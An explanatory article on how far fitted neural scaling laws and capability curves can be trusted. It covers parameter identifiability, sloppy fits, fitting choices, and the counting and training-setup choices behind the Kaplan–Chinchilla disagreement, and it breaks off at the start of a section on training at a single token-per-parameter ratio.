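# How far fitted scaling laws and capability curves can be trusted: parameter identifiability, fitting choices and safety thresholds

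## The curves that are fitted, and when data determine their parameters

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts an AI language model's error from its size, the amount of text it was trained on, or the computing power used to train it. Researchers train several small models, measure the error of each, and fit a curve to the results. Developers then extend the curve to much larger models to settle the size of a large training run beforehand, because these runs are so expensive that they can usually afford only one. Other fitted curves show how often a finished AI system succeeds at tasks of a given length, and how the length of tasks that systems can complete has grown from one release to the next. Companies and governments can tie safety measures to numbers from these curves.

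All of these curves contain constants, called fitted parameters, that an analyst estimates from data. They are different from model parameters, which are the weights inside an AI model. A curve can pass close to every data point even when the data barely constrain its fitted parameters.

### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss, L, measures the error of those predictions, so lower is better. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

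In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that this loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities: the number of model parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

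The three quantities are not independent. When a model processes a token, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes

C ≈ 6ND

operations. The approximation leaves out some costs, such as the part of the work that grows with the length of the text in view. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked it against a detailed count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the detailed count came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. They included in N the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, while Kaplan and colleagues left them out, and this is part of why the two groups disagreed about how to spend compute.

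### The additive law and the best use of a budget

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each and proposed this formula for the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. They interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The term A/N^α is the loss added by finite model size, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters does worse than an ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, because the model takes a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms fall as N and D grow, and the coefficients A and B set their scale.

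Their published estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. At these values, doubling N removes about 21 per cent of the size penalty, and doubling D removes about 18 per cent of the data penalty. The team tested its conclusions by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Most of that is the floor, E. Developers can influence only the remaining 0.25 or so, which the fit must divide correctly between the size and data terms.

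The formula's main use is to find the compute-optimal split, the division of a budget between model size and data that gives the lowest loss. Fix C. Choosing N then also settles D, because D = C/6N. Substituting this into the law leaves a function of N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

A larger model lowers the second term and raises the third, since it leaves money for fewer tokens. The minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

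−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N and rearranging gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. In words, at the best split a model one per cent larger would gain exactly as much as it lost from having one per cent less data. Collecting the powers of N gives

N* = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

and D* = C/6N*, which grows as C to the power α/(α+β).

The exponent of C depends only on α and β, while the coefficients A and B appear only in the factor in front. An analyst with good exponents and poor coefficients therefore knows how fast the best model size grows with compute, but not what it is at any particular budget. At the published exponents (α = 0.34, β = 0.28), an error that doubles αA/βB roughly triples N*. If the exponents were equal, N* and D* would both grow as the square root of C, and the number of tokens per parameter would be the same at every scale. With the published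 exponents, that number instead about doubles for each thousandfold increase in compute. A small gap between the two estimated exponents therefore determines whether a rule such as "20 tokens per parameter" holds at every scale or only near the budgets where it was measured.

### Two curves for capability

Loss is a poor guide to what a system can do for a user, so evaluators also measure success on tasks. They collect tasks, time skilled people on each one, and record whether the AI system completes it. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, can describe the decline:

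P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, s is the steepness of the decline, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one minute to two is the same size step as going from one hour to two.

The other capability curve plots such a measure against release date. If the logarithm of h rises along a straight line, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time. Extending the line gives a forecast of when systems will reach a given task length. Each point comes from an earlier logistic fit, so errors in those fits carry over into the trend.

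### How a fit works, and how uncertain it is

Fitting any of these curves means choosing the parameter values that bring the curve closest to the data. The gap between the curve and one observation is a residual. Hoffmann and colleagues took residuals between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, so that a residual of 0.01 is an error of about one per cent. The fitting loss combines all the residuals into one number, which an optimiser, a program that searches through parameter values, tries to make as small as possible. (The fitting loss measures a curve. It has nothing to do with the loss L of an AI model.)

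The simplest fitting loss adds up squared residuals, but squaring gives a single bad training run a great deal of influence. Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. For a residual z and a cut-off δ, it equals ½z² when |z| is at most δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) beyond that. They set δ to 0.001. A run that misses the curve by 2 per cent then adds about 13 times as much to the loss as one that misses by 0.2 per cent, compared with 100 times as much under squared loss. They found that with larger values of δ, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly. At the value they chose, many low-compute runs counted as outliers, and high-compute runs had the most influence on the fit.

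A fit returns one best value for each parameter, but a different set of runs would have given different values. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that if the experiment were repeated many times, the resulting ranges would contain the true value a stated share of the time, often 95 per cent. Because repeating hundreds of training runs is impractical, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw a random sample of the same size from the runs they have, allowing repeats, and refit the curve. They do this many times and use the spread of the refitted values to estimate the uncertainty.

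Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's runs from a published figure and refitted the additive law to 4,000 resamples of those runs. They estimated A at 482, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 125, and B at 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. They estimated the exponents at 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, and E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

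Comparison with the coefficients makes the exponents look better measured than they are. At N = 1 billion, raising α alone by 0.02 shrinks the term A/N^α by about a third, far more than the scatter in the data could hide. The refitted curves can therefore stay close to the data only if the errors in α and A compensate, with a higher α accompanied by a higher A. Individual standard errors do not show this relationship. Describing it requires other concepts, mostly from statistics and systems biology.

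### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, perfect data would allow only one value for it. In the formula y = abx, neither a nor b is identifiable. If the data follow y = 6x, then a = 2 and b = 3 fit exactly, but so do a = 1 and b = 6. More data or more precise measurements of y cannot separate a from b, because only their product affects y. *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, by Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, which studies models of signalling inside cells, describes the misfit between curve and data as a landscape. In that landscape, structural non-identifiability appears as an endless flat valley, which in this example follows the curve ab = 6. To remove it, the analyst must measure something new, such as a on its own, or replace the product with a single parameter.

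The same thing can happen in a scaling law. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) compared five algorithms for training language models and wanted to estimate the factor ρ by which each algorithm multiplies a model's effective size. They wrote the size term as A/(ρN)^α. That equals (A/ρ^α)/N^α, so a change in A can always cancel the effect of a change in ρ. They therefore estimated A and α on one reference algorithm, held them fixed, and fitted ρ for the others. The resulting ρ is meaningful only relative to the reference algorithm.

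Practical identifiability depends on the data actually available. Take a floor plus a power law, y = E + A/x^α, with true values E = 1, A = 1,000 and α = 0.5, measured only between x = 1 and x = 100. Over that range y falls from 1,001 to 101, so it stays far above the floor. Exact measurements would still determine all three parameters. At x = 1, 10 and 100 the values are 1,001, 317.2 and 101, and the ratio of the successive drops, 683.8 to 216.2, equals 10^α, which gives α and then A and E. But suppose each measurement carries an error of 2 per cent. Changing E to 0 or 3 shifts predictions in the measured range by no more than about 2 per cent, so the data cannot distinguish these floors. At x = 100 million, however, the three versions predict 0.1, 1.1 and 3.1, a thirtyfold range.

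*A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that practical identifiability has no universally accepted mathematical definition. Raue and colleagues count a parameter as identifiable if its confidence interval is finite. That criterion is too weak for planning a training run, since an interval for α from 0.1 to 0.9 is finite but too wide to be useful. For scaling laws, a sensible requirement is an interval narrow enough for the decision at hand.

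Raue and colleagues recommend the profile likelihood for finding such ranges. The analyst fixes one parameter, refits all the others, records the lowest misfit, and repeats this for a range of fixed values. If the misfit stays flat, the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. If the misfit has a minimum but never rises past the threshold for the chosen confidence level on one side, the data do not limit the parameter in that direction, and it is practically non-identifiable. If the misfit crosses the threshold on both sides, the crossing points are the ends of the confidence interval. Because the other parameters are refitted at each step, the method shows when they can compensate for a change in the fixed one, which varying one parameter while holding the others constant would miss.

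A more common method, which takes less computation, estimates the interval from the curvature of the misfit at its minimum. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, reviewed cases from synthetic biology in which such intervals came out too wide, too narrow, or finite for a parameter that the data did not bound at all. The curvature at the minimum does not indicate whether the misfit levels off farther away. When practical identifiability is weak, the review suggests collecting more informative data or simplifying the formula until the existing data can support it.

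### Sloppy models and the condition number

Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, call a model sloppy if its behaviour depends on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the rest. Their standard example is a sum of decaying exponentials with unknown rates, where speeding up one decay can compensate for slowing another and leave the total almost unchanged. The additive law belongs to the same family, because A/N^α can be written as e^(ln A − α ln N), which is a decaying exponential in ln N.

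The Jacobian shows where the compensation comes from. It has one row for each training run and one column for each fitted parameter, and each entry gives how much that run's prediction changes when that parameter changes slightly. If two columns are nearly proportional, a change in one parameter can be almost offset in every run by a change in the other, so the data cannot separate them. In the additive law, the column for A contains N^(−α), and the column for α contains N^(−α) multiplied by −A ln N. Over a narrow range of model sizes, ln N is nearly constant. In the experiments of Volkova and colleagues, model sizes ran from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters, a thirtyfold range, but ln N rose only from 17.7 to 21.1, so the two columns were close to proportional.

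When Volkova and colleagues refitted the curve with one run left out at a time, A for the standard training algorithm AdamW came out at 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, while the exponent α varied by only 0.03 around 0.49. The refitted pairs of A and α lay along curves on which A/N^α stayed constant, so the predicted losses hardly changed. The fitted loss floor also varied between training algorithms, from 1.80 to 2.11, although the entropy of text should not depend on the algorithm. Comparing algorithms by their separately fitted exponents, as other researchers had done, is unsafe on data like these.

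The condition number measures how unevenly the data constrain different combinations of the fitted parameters. It is calculated from the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian, by dividing the largest by the smallest. Each eigenvalue measures how steeply the misfit rises along one combination of parameters. The data determine combinations with large eigenvalues, called stiff, more precisely than those with small eigenvalues, called sloppy. Uncertainty along a combination is inversely proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, so at a condition number of 10,000 the data constrain the best-determined combination 100 times as tightly as the worst.

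Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, computed this number for the additive law on 75 simulated, noise-free runs with true exponents of 0.465 and 0.155. It was about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The two flattest directions pointed almost entirely along A and B, while the steepest were mostly α and β. The law was still structurally identifiable, since they recovered all five parameters almost exactly from noise-free data with a suitable algorithm. But even small errors could move the estimates far along the two flattest directions.

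The size of that figure should be interpreted with some caution because eigenvalues depend on units. Transtrum and colleagues point out that expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes the eigenvalues but not the predictions. Here, a coefficient of 400 and an exponent of 0.3 are on very different scales, and fitting ln A instead of A would multiply the corresponding entry of JᵀJ by 160,000. Part of the 3.5 × 10¹¹ therefore reflects how the formula is written, although A and α compensate for each other whatever units are used.

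A sloppy model can still predict well even when its individual parameters are uncertain. Transtrum and colleagues explain that its predictions are reliable if they depend on the same stiff parameter combinations that the data constrain, and that this mostly holds when the model interpolates between observations. Scaling laws are usually used to extrapolate, and a forecast for a model a thousand times larger can depend on the combinations that small runs did not constrain, as happened with the floor in the toy example.

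### Noise, wrong formulas and failed optimisation

Poor estimates have three sources. The most familiar is noise in the data, which is the only one the bootstrap measures. Two runs with the same N and D end at slightly different losses because their random starting weights differ. Measurement adds further error. Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, had to read losses off a colour scale, to an accuracy of about 0.01. More runs help slowly, since standard errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs.

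If the formula is wrong, more runs of the same kind will not remove the resulting errors. The additive law assumes that model size (N) and data (D) act independently, so that doubling N lowers the loss by the same amount whatever D is. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on a grid of 404 configurations and found that N and D interacted across the whole grid. In most places, raising both lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The additive law's residuals were small in the middle of the grid but grew to several per cent, with opposite signs, in the corners where N and D were most out of balance, whereas noise alone would have produced no such pattern. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), flexible machine-learning curves fitted to the Chinchilla data also outperformed the additive law, cutting the average squared error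 on held-out runs almost in half, although such curves give no parameters to interpret.

Czech and colleagues isolated this source of error by generating noise-free losses from the published Chinchilla formula. They then estimated the best allocation with a popular shortcut that treats the loss at a fixed budget as a parabola in log N. When model sizes ranged from one-sixteenth of the optimum to 16 times the optimum, the shortcut underestimated the best number of tokens by about 5 per cent. A bootstrap cannot detect this bias because it fits the same wrong curve to every resample.

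The last source is failed optimisation, where the optimiser misses better parameter values. The fitting loss of a scaling law can have several local minima, so Hoffmann and colleagues started their search from a grid of 4,500 points and kept the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, wrote an algorithm that can prove how low the fitting loss goes, and applied it to four published sets of runs. A standard search from 3,125 starting points had stopped at losses between 2 and 180 per cent above the true minimum. A better search fixes this, but not the ambiguity that remains when quite different parameters fit almost as well as those at the minimum.

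Sloppiness makes each of these errors worse, since any small disturbance can move the estimates far along directions in which the fit barely changes. It also makes failed optimisation hard to notice. Czech and colleagues explain that an optimiser makes rapid progress in the steep directions, then meets its stopping rule before the coefficients A and B have converged.

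## Deciding what to count and at what scale: why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Before fitting a curve, an analyst must decide which weights count towards N, which operations count towards C, and how large the trained models will be. These decisions explain much of the best-known disagreement about scaling laws, which is over how quickly model size should grow with the compute budget.

Both papers described the compute-optimal model size as a power of the compute budget, N* ∝ C^a, so the optimal number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). Kaplan and colleagues put a at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways, got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The 0.46 came from the additive law, and Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in that fit.

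If a developer's compute budget grows by a factor of 100 and a = 0.73, the best model has about 29 times as many parameters and is trained on only 3.5 times as many tokens. With a = 0.50, both grow tenfold. The gap widens as the budget grows further. At Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's formula gives roughly 800 billion parameters, while Chinchilla has 70 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP. The older rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. By then developers had built several models in the older style, such as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that switching to the better rule helped as much as multiplying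 the compute budget by 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

That settles which rule was better at these scales, but it doesn't explain why careful measurements had produced the other one. Kaplan's raw data are not public, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so later researchers had to retrain similar models or simulate them.

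### An adjustment and a first suspect

The exponent of 0.73 was already corrected down from 0.88, which would have made the model 58 times larger for 100 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained most models with a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens per update. Above a critical batch size, adding more tokens to each update hardly reduces the number of updates needed, so the extra compute is mostly wasted. They estimated this critical size at about 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.76 tokens, where L is the loss. That is about 94,000 tokens at a loss of 5, typical of a very weak model, and about 1.1 million at a loss of 3. The fixed batch was therefore far too large for the weakest models but reasonable for the strongest.

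To compensate, they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a very small batch, dividing C by one plus the ratio of the actual batch size to the critical batch size. The divisor is 6.6 at a loss of 5 and 1.5 at a loss of 3. The adjustment therefore reduced compute by a larger factor for low-compute runs than for high-compute ones, which widened the range of compute values and lowered the slope from 0.88 to 0.73.

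Hoffmann and colleagues suspected a different cause, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The learning rate usually rises from near zero during a warmup and then falls, often along a cosine curve. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for nearly all their runs, with 3,000 steps of warmup and then a decay to zero by step 250,000. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be in a run planned to end at that point. On this account, the fixed schedule understated what models could achieve with little data and distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and data.

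Hoffmann et al. showed that a learning-rate decay mismatched to the training length raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent relating optimal model size to compute. They also pointed to model size as a reason for the disagreement, since many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million.

### Correcting the set-up step by step

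Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, then removed the unusual features of its method one at a time. Their analysis used more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and 12 compute budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a straight line to log size against log budget.

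They did this on two datasets. OpenWebText2 consists of pages linked from Reddit and resembles the data Kaplan and colleagues used. RefinedWeb is a filtered web crawl, closer to part of the Chinchilla data.

| Stage | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb | R² (in the same order) | Best tokens per counted parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the original set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 | 0.998, 0.999 | 8 to 1,536 |
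| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 0.998, 0.998 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 | 0.994, 0.993 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.999, 0.998 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.998, 0.997 | 14 to 16 |

The biggest change came from counting the last layer, or head, which turns the model's internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The head has as many weights as the model's width times the vocabulary size, and each weight is used in a multiplication. The embedding has the same shape but only looks vectors up, which takes almost no compute. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N because the losses of models with different depths then fell on a single line. Their head seems to have shared its weights with the embedding, and Porian and colleagues suggest that this is why Kaplan and colleagues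 also left out the head's compute, although sharing weights saves memory without removing any multiplications.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the head makes up 94 per cent of the smallest model in the experiment and 8 per cent of the largest. If the head is not counted, the smallest model appears to have 0.33 million parameters instead of 5.2 million, so training it takes almost 16 times the recorded compute. For the largest model the factor is only 1.09. Among models with the same recorded budget, the smallest have therefore received far more compute than the larger ones, and look better than they should. Because this advantage shrinks as models grow, the apparent best size is too low at small budgets and about right at large ones, which makes the line between them too steep.

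The warmup distorted small runs in another way. It lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens. At many of the smaller budgets, the best number of tokens was close to or below that, so small models had to train longer than would otherwise have been best to get past the warmup. This made their data needs look larger than they were, and past that point the best number of tokens rose only slowly with compute. Model size therefore had to rise fast, since the budget fixes the product of the two.

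Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to as many tokens as the model has parameters, which lowered the exponent to about 0.60. In a side experiment, they trained a model with 108 million parameters on about 2.1 billion tokens. Warmups of 0.25 to 4 tokens per parameter gave losses within 0.02 of each other. A warmup of 16 tokens per parameter, or about 1.7 billion tokens, was close to the original warmup length and raised the loss by about 0.05.

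Matching the decay to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, made much less difference. The original schedule stretched over 131 billion tokens, but the best run at each budget here used no more than 10 billion, by which point the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent. Giving every run its own full decay lowered the loss substantially, but moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. This can happen if decay lowers the loss by similar amounts for all model sizes at a given budget, because the best size then stays the same.

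The final stage addressed the batch size. With 524,000 tokens per update, the best small models trained for only a few hundred updates, which was probably too few. Porian and colleagues ran 642 small training runs to find good settings for each model size. Their batches ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest. They also had to adjust β₂ (unrelated to the exponent β), which controls how many past updates the training algorithm AdamW averages over when estimating the size of the gradients. Small batches give noisier gradients, which need a longer average. With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent was 0.518 on one dataset and 0.497 on the other. On RefinedWeb, the predicted model size at Chinchilla's budget was within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's.

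The tuning runs all used 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, so the chosen settings might favour models trained at that ratio and make the result circular. The team estimated that ideal tuning at every ratio would have shifted the result by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value. That estimate covers only the smaller models and budgets, though the settings matter most there.

The size of each step could depend on the order of the corrections, but for tuning, at least, the order hardly mattered. In an extra experiment, the team kept the tuned settings but restored the long warmup and again left the head uncounted. This gave an exponent of 0.717 on RefinedWeb, close to the adjusted 0.73. Tuning therefore lowered the exponent by about 0.12 with the other two errors in place, and by about 0.11 once they were corrected (both comparisons leave out decay).

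The close agreement between the two datasets also weakens the case that text quality explains differences in the exponent. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian's team got a lower value on the same dataset and suspects that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data.

### A cube root that bends the line

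Pearce and Song (2024) approached the problem mostly with algebra in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They started from the Chinchilla formula, which uses total parameters, and derived what an analyst would find by excluding embeddings and studying smaller models.

Write M for the non-embedding parameters and N for the total. A standard transformer layer of width w has about 12w² weights, so a model with l layers has M ≈ 12lw². If designers keep the ratio of width to depth fixed as models grow, l is proportional to w, M grows as w³, and the width grows as the cube root of M. The embedding holds one vector of length w for each token in the vocabulary, so it grows as the cube root of M too. Hence

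N = M + ωM^(1/3)

where ω depends on the vocabulary size and the shape of the model. Fitting this form to the Chinchilla models, with the exponent left free, gave ω = 47,491 and an exponent of 0.34, very close to one third. With that ω, embeddings are less than 5 per cent of a model with a billion other parameters. At about 10 million they are half of the total, and at 100,000 they outweigh everything else by a factor of 22.

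Let C′ = 6MD be the compute without embeddings. The Chinchilla formula then becomes

L = E + A/(M + ωM^(1/3))^α + B·(6M/C′)^β

For large models the cube-root term is negligible, and the best M grows as C′ to the power β/(α+β), as before. For very small models the cube-root term dominates, and the size penalty is approximately a constant divided by M^(α/3), so the best M grows as C′ to the power β/(α/3+β). With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the power is 0.51 for large models and 0.76 for very small ones, so no single power law can describe both.

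The slope does not move smoothly from one value to the other, either. Putting the same constants into Pearce and Song's formula gives a local slope of about 0.98 near 2 million non-embedding parameters, 0.85 at 10 million and 0.56 at 330 million. The slope of a single straight line through this range is an average of these local slopes, so it depends on the range of model sizes.

To see what that average would be, they simulated learning curves for 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, which is about the range Kaplan and colleagues covered. They took the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 with the published Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones. Because the simulated data followed the Chinchilla law exactly, with no noise, warmup or poorly tuned optimiser, the way of counting and the range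 of sizes were enough to produce an exponent close to 0.73.

The simulation assumes that the Chinchilla law holds for models much smaller than the ones it was fitted to. Its smallest model has about 440,000 total parameters, a hundredth of the smallest Chinchilla model. Pearce and Song partly addressed this by training five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters. They found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted total parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings from the same runs. Five models this small, with a context of only 16 tokens, are little evidence for an exponent, but the comparison isolates the effect of the counting convention because nothing else changed.

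The same approach explains a second discrepancy, in how loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as C^(−0.057), while the Chinchilla formula implies an exponent of 0.155, or 0.178 with the corrected constants. The two exponents are not directly comparable, because Chinchilla's applies only to the part of the loss above the floor E, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also points out. When Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to their simulated data, using non-embedding compute and small models, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

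### How far the two explanations agree

The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to. One concerns uncounted compute in the last layer and the other uncounted parameters in the embedding, but each omission comes from essentially one matrix, whose dimensions are vocabulary size and model width. The corrections are almost the same size, and both matter most in small models.

Neither study supports decay as the main cause. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, the exponent was 0.46 with a single decay schedule per model, 0.49 with several, as in the Chinchilla study, and 0.49 with no decay. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' hypothesis, moving from one schedule to several should lower the exponent, but it rose slightly. A difference of 0.03 from five models means little, but there is no sign of an effect large enough to explain the gap. Choosing a good learning rate for each model had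 a larger effect, lowering the exponent from 0.58 to 0.49. Hoffmann and colleagues were closer to the truth if "schedule" includes the warmup, though Porian and colleagues think they mainly meant the decay.

The studies differ in how much they attribute to counting. Pearce and Song attribute roughly the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73 to it. In the retraining experiments by Porian and colleagues, correcting the count removed 0.13 to 0.17 of a total gap of about 0.34, changing the warmup removed another 0.10, and tuning removed most of the rest. Part of this difference arises because the studies set out to explain different figures. Pearce and Song started from 0.73, which the batch-size adjustment had already corrected for some of the error, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88.

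Some disagreement remains after allowing for that. If miscounting alone raises the exponent to between 0.74 and 0.78, the long warmup should have raised it further, but Porian and colleagues measured only 0.717 with both errors present and the optimiser tuned. The simulation probably overstates the effect of counting somewhat, as Pearce and Song suspect. A cleaner test would change only the count in fully tuned models at the original scale, but neither paper reports one. The retraining experiments are the better guide to the size of each contribution, since they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song's experiments and roughly matched the original study. The algebra is more useful for predicting when another study will have the same problem.

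*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes both explanations without choosing between them. It altered the analysis behind the Chinchilla guidance to test it and found that the guidance still held.

### A near-perfect fit to the wrong slope

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, up to a maximum of 1. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the mistaken exponent, R² was 0.998 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other. For the final, corrected exponent, it was 0.998 and 0.997. It was lowest after the warmup correction, when the exponent was already much closer to the truth. Quality of fit would therefore have given no reason to reject the first of the five analyses, which produced the mistaken exponent.

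Confidence intervals did not reveal these errors either. On RefinedWeb, the interval for the reproduced exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85, far from 0.5. Such intervals reflect scatter around the fitted line, and these errors caused very little scatter. The uncounted head, the long warmup and the oversized batch all affect small models most, and their effects fade gradually as models grow, so they change the line's slope but leave the points close to it.

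When Porian and colleagues plotted the best loss at each compute budget, the curve from the original set-up nearly coincided with the curve from the fully corrected one. Poor training had made the small models' losses too high, but leaving the output head out of the count had made their compute look too low, and the two errors happened to cancel. The original set-up could therefore have forecast loss accurately even though its advice on model size was badly wrong.

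In the reproduction, the best number of tokens per counted parameter fell from more than 1,500 at the smallest budget to 8 at the largest, a range wide enough to suggest a problem with the small runs. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed that two of their laws contradicted each other. Their compute law predicted that loss would fall as C^(−0.050), but data would grow so slowly under their allocation that their data law allowed loss to fall only as about C^(−0.03). The two predictions crossed at around a trillion parameters. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, and conjectured that it might mark the limit of what models can learn from text. If data had grown as C^0.5 instead, their data law would have allowed loss to fall as about C^(−0.048), nearly removing the contradiction.

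A more routine check is to fit different parts of the range separately. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the first, middle and last thirds of their frontier and got different slopes, which suggested that the best models for very large budgets might be even smaller than they had estimated. The local slopes in Pearce and Song's analysis vary far more, so dropping the smallest models would have lowered the fitted exponent noticeably. Another check is to extrapolate the fit to larger runs. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the best losses from each stage, and it predicted larger runs well only after they had tuned the optimiser.

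### Which parameters to count

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that the counting convention matters. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that for two-layer transformers, the best model size and the best amount of data grew with compute at nearly equal rates when N included embeddings. Without embeddings, the exponent was 0.742 for model size and 0.386 for data. These figures are approximate, since the two should add up to 1 if C = 6ND. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studied a quite different design, in which artificial neurons exchange discrete pulses. Two estimation methods gave model-size exponents of 0.748 and 0.745 with embeddings excluded. Both methods used the same definition of N, so their close agreement doesn't rule out an error that comes from that definition.

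Pearce and Song recommend that all future studies report total parameters and total compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of how researchers fit scaling laws, also identifies the treatment of embeddings as a major factor in the Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement. But *Predictable Scale* (2025) found evidence for excluding embeddings when it fitted its scaling law with and without them in N. The two versions made similar predictions near the fitted data, and further out the version without embeddings had less than a quarter of the other's error.

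These results conflict only if a single number has to measure both how much compute a model uses and what it can learn. The formula C = 6ND makes this easy to assume, because the same N goes into the compute budget and the loss formula. The budget has to include every operation the hardware performs, even those in the last layer, called the head. Which measure of size best predicts loss is an empirical question, and embedding weights may well contribute less than others. DeepSeek partly separated the two. Porian and colleagues report that it compared three measures of model size and got the best predictions of loss at large scale from one that included the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, but ignored the head. At that scale the head is a small fraction of the model, so ignoring it does little harm. But in a fit that relies on models of a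 few million parameters, the same choice can move the exponent by more than 0.1.

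## Choosing training runs that can separate the parameters

A team can count every weight and operation correctly and still choose training runs from which it cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training data. Quite different fits will then match the runs equally well, whatever the fitting method. Those fits may give different predictions for models unlike the ones trained, which are usually the models the team wants to know about.

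Following the Chinchilla advice too closely can easily lead to this problem. About 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable ratio for training one model, so some groups have trained all their pilot models at one fixed ratio, or at a few similar ones, and fitted a scaling law to the results. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) worked out what such runs can and cannot determine.

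### What runs at a single ratio determine

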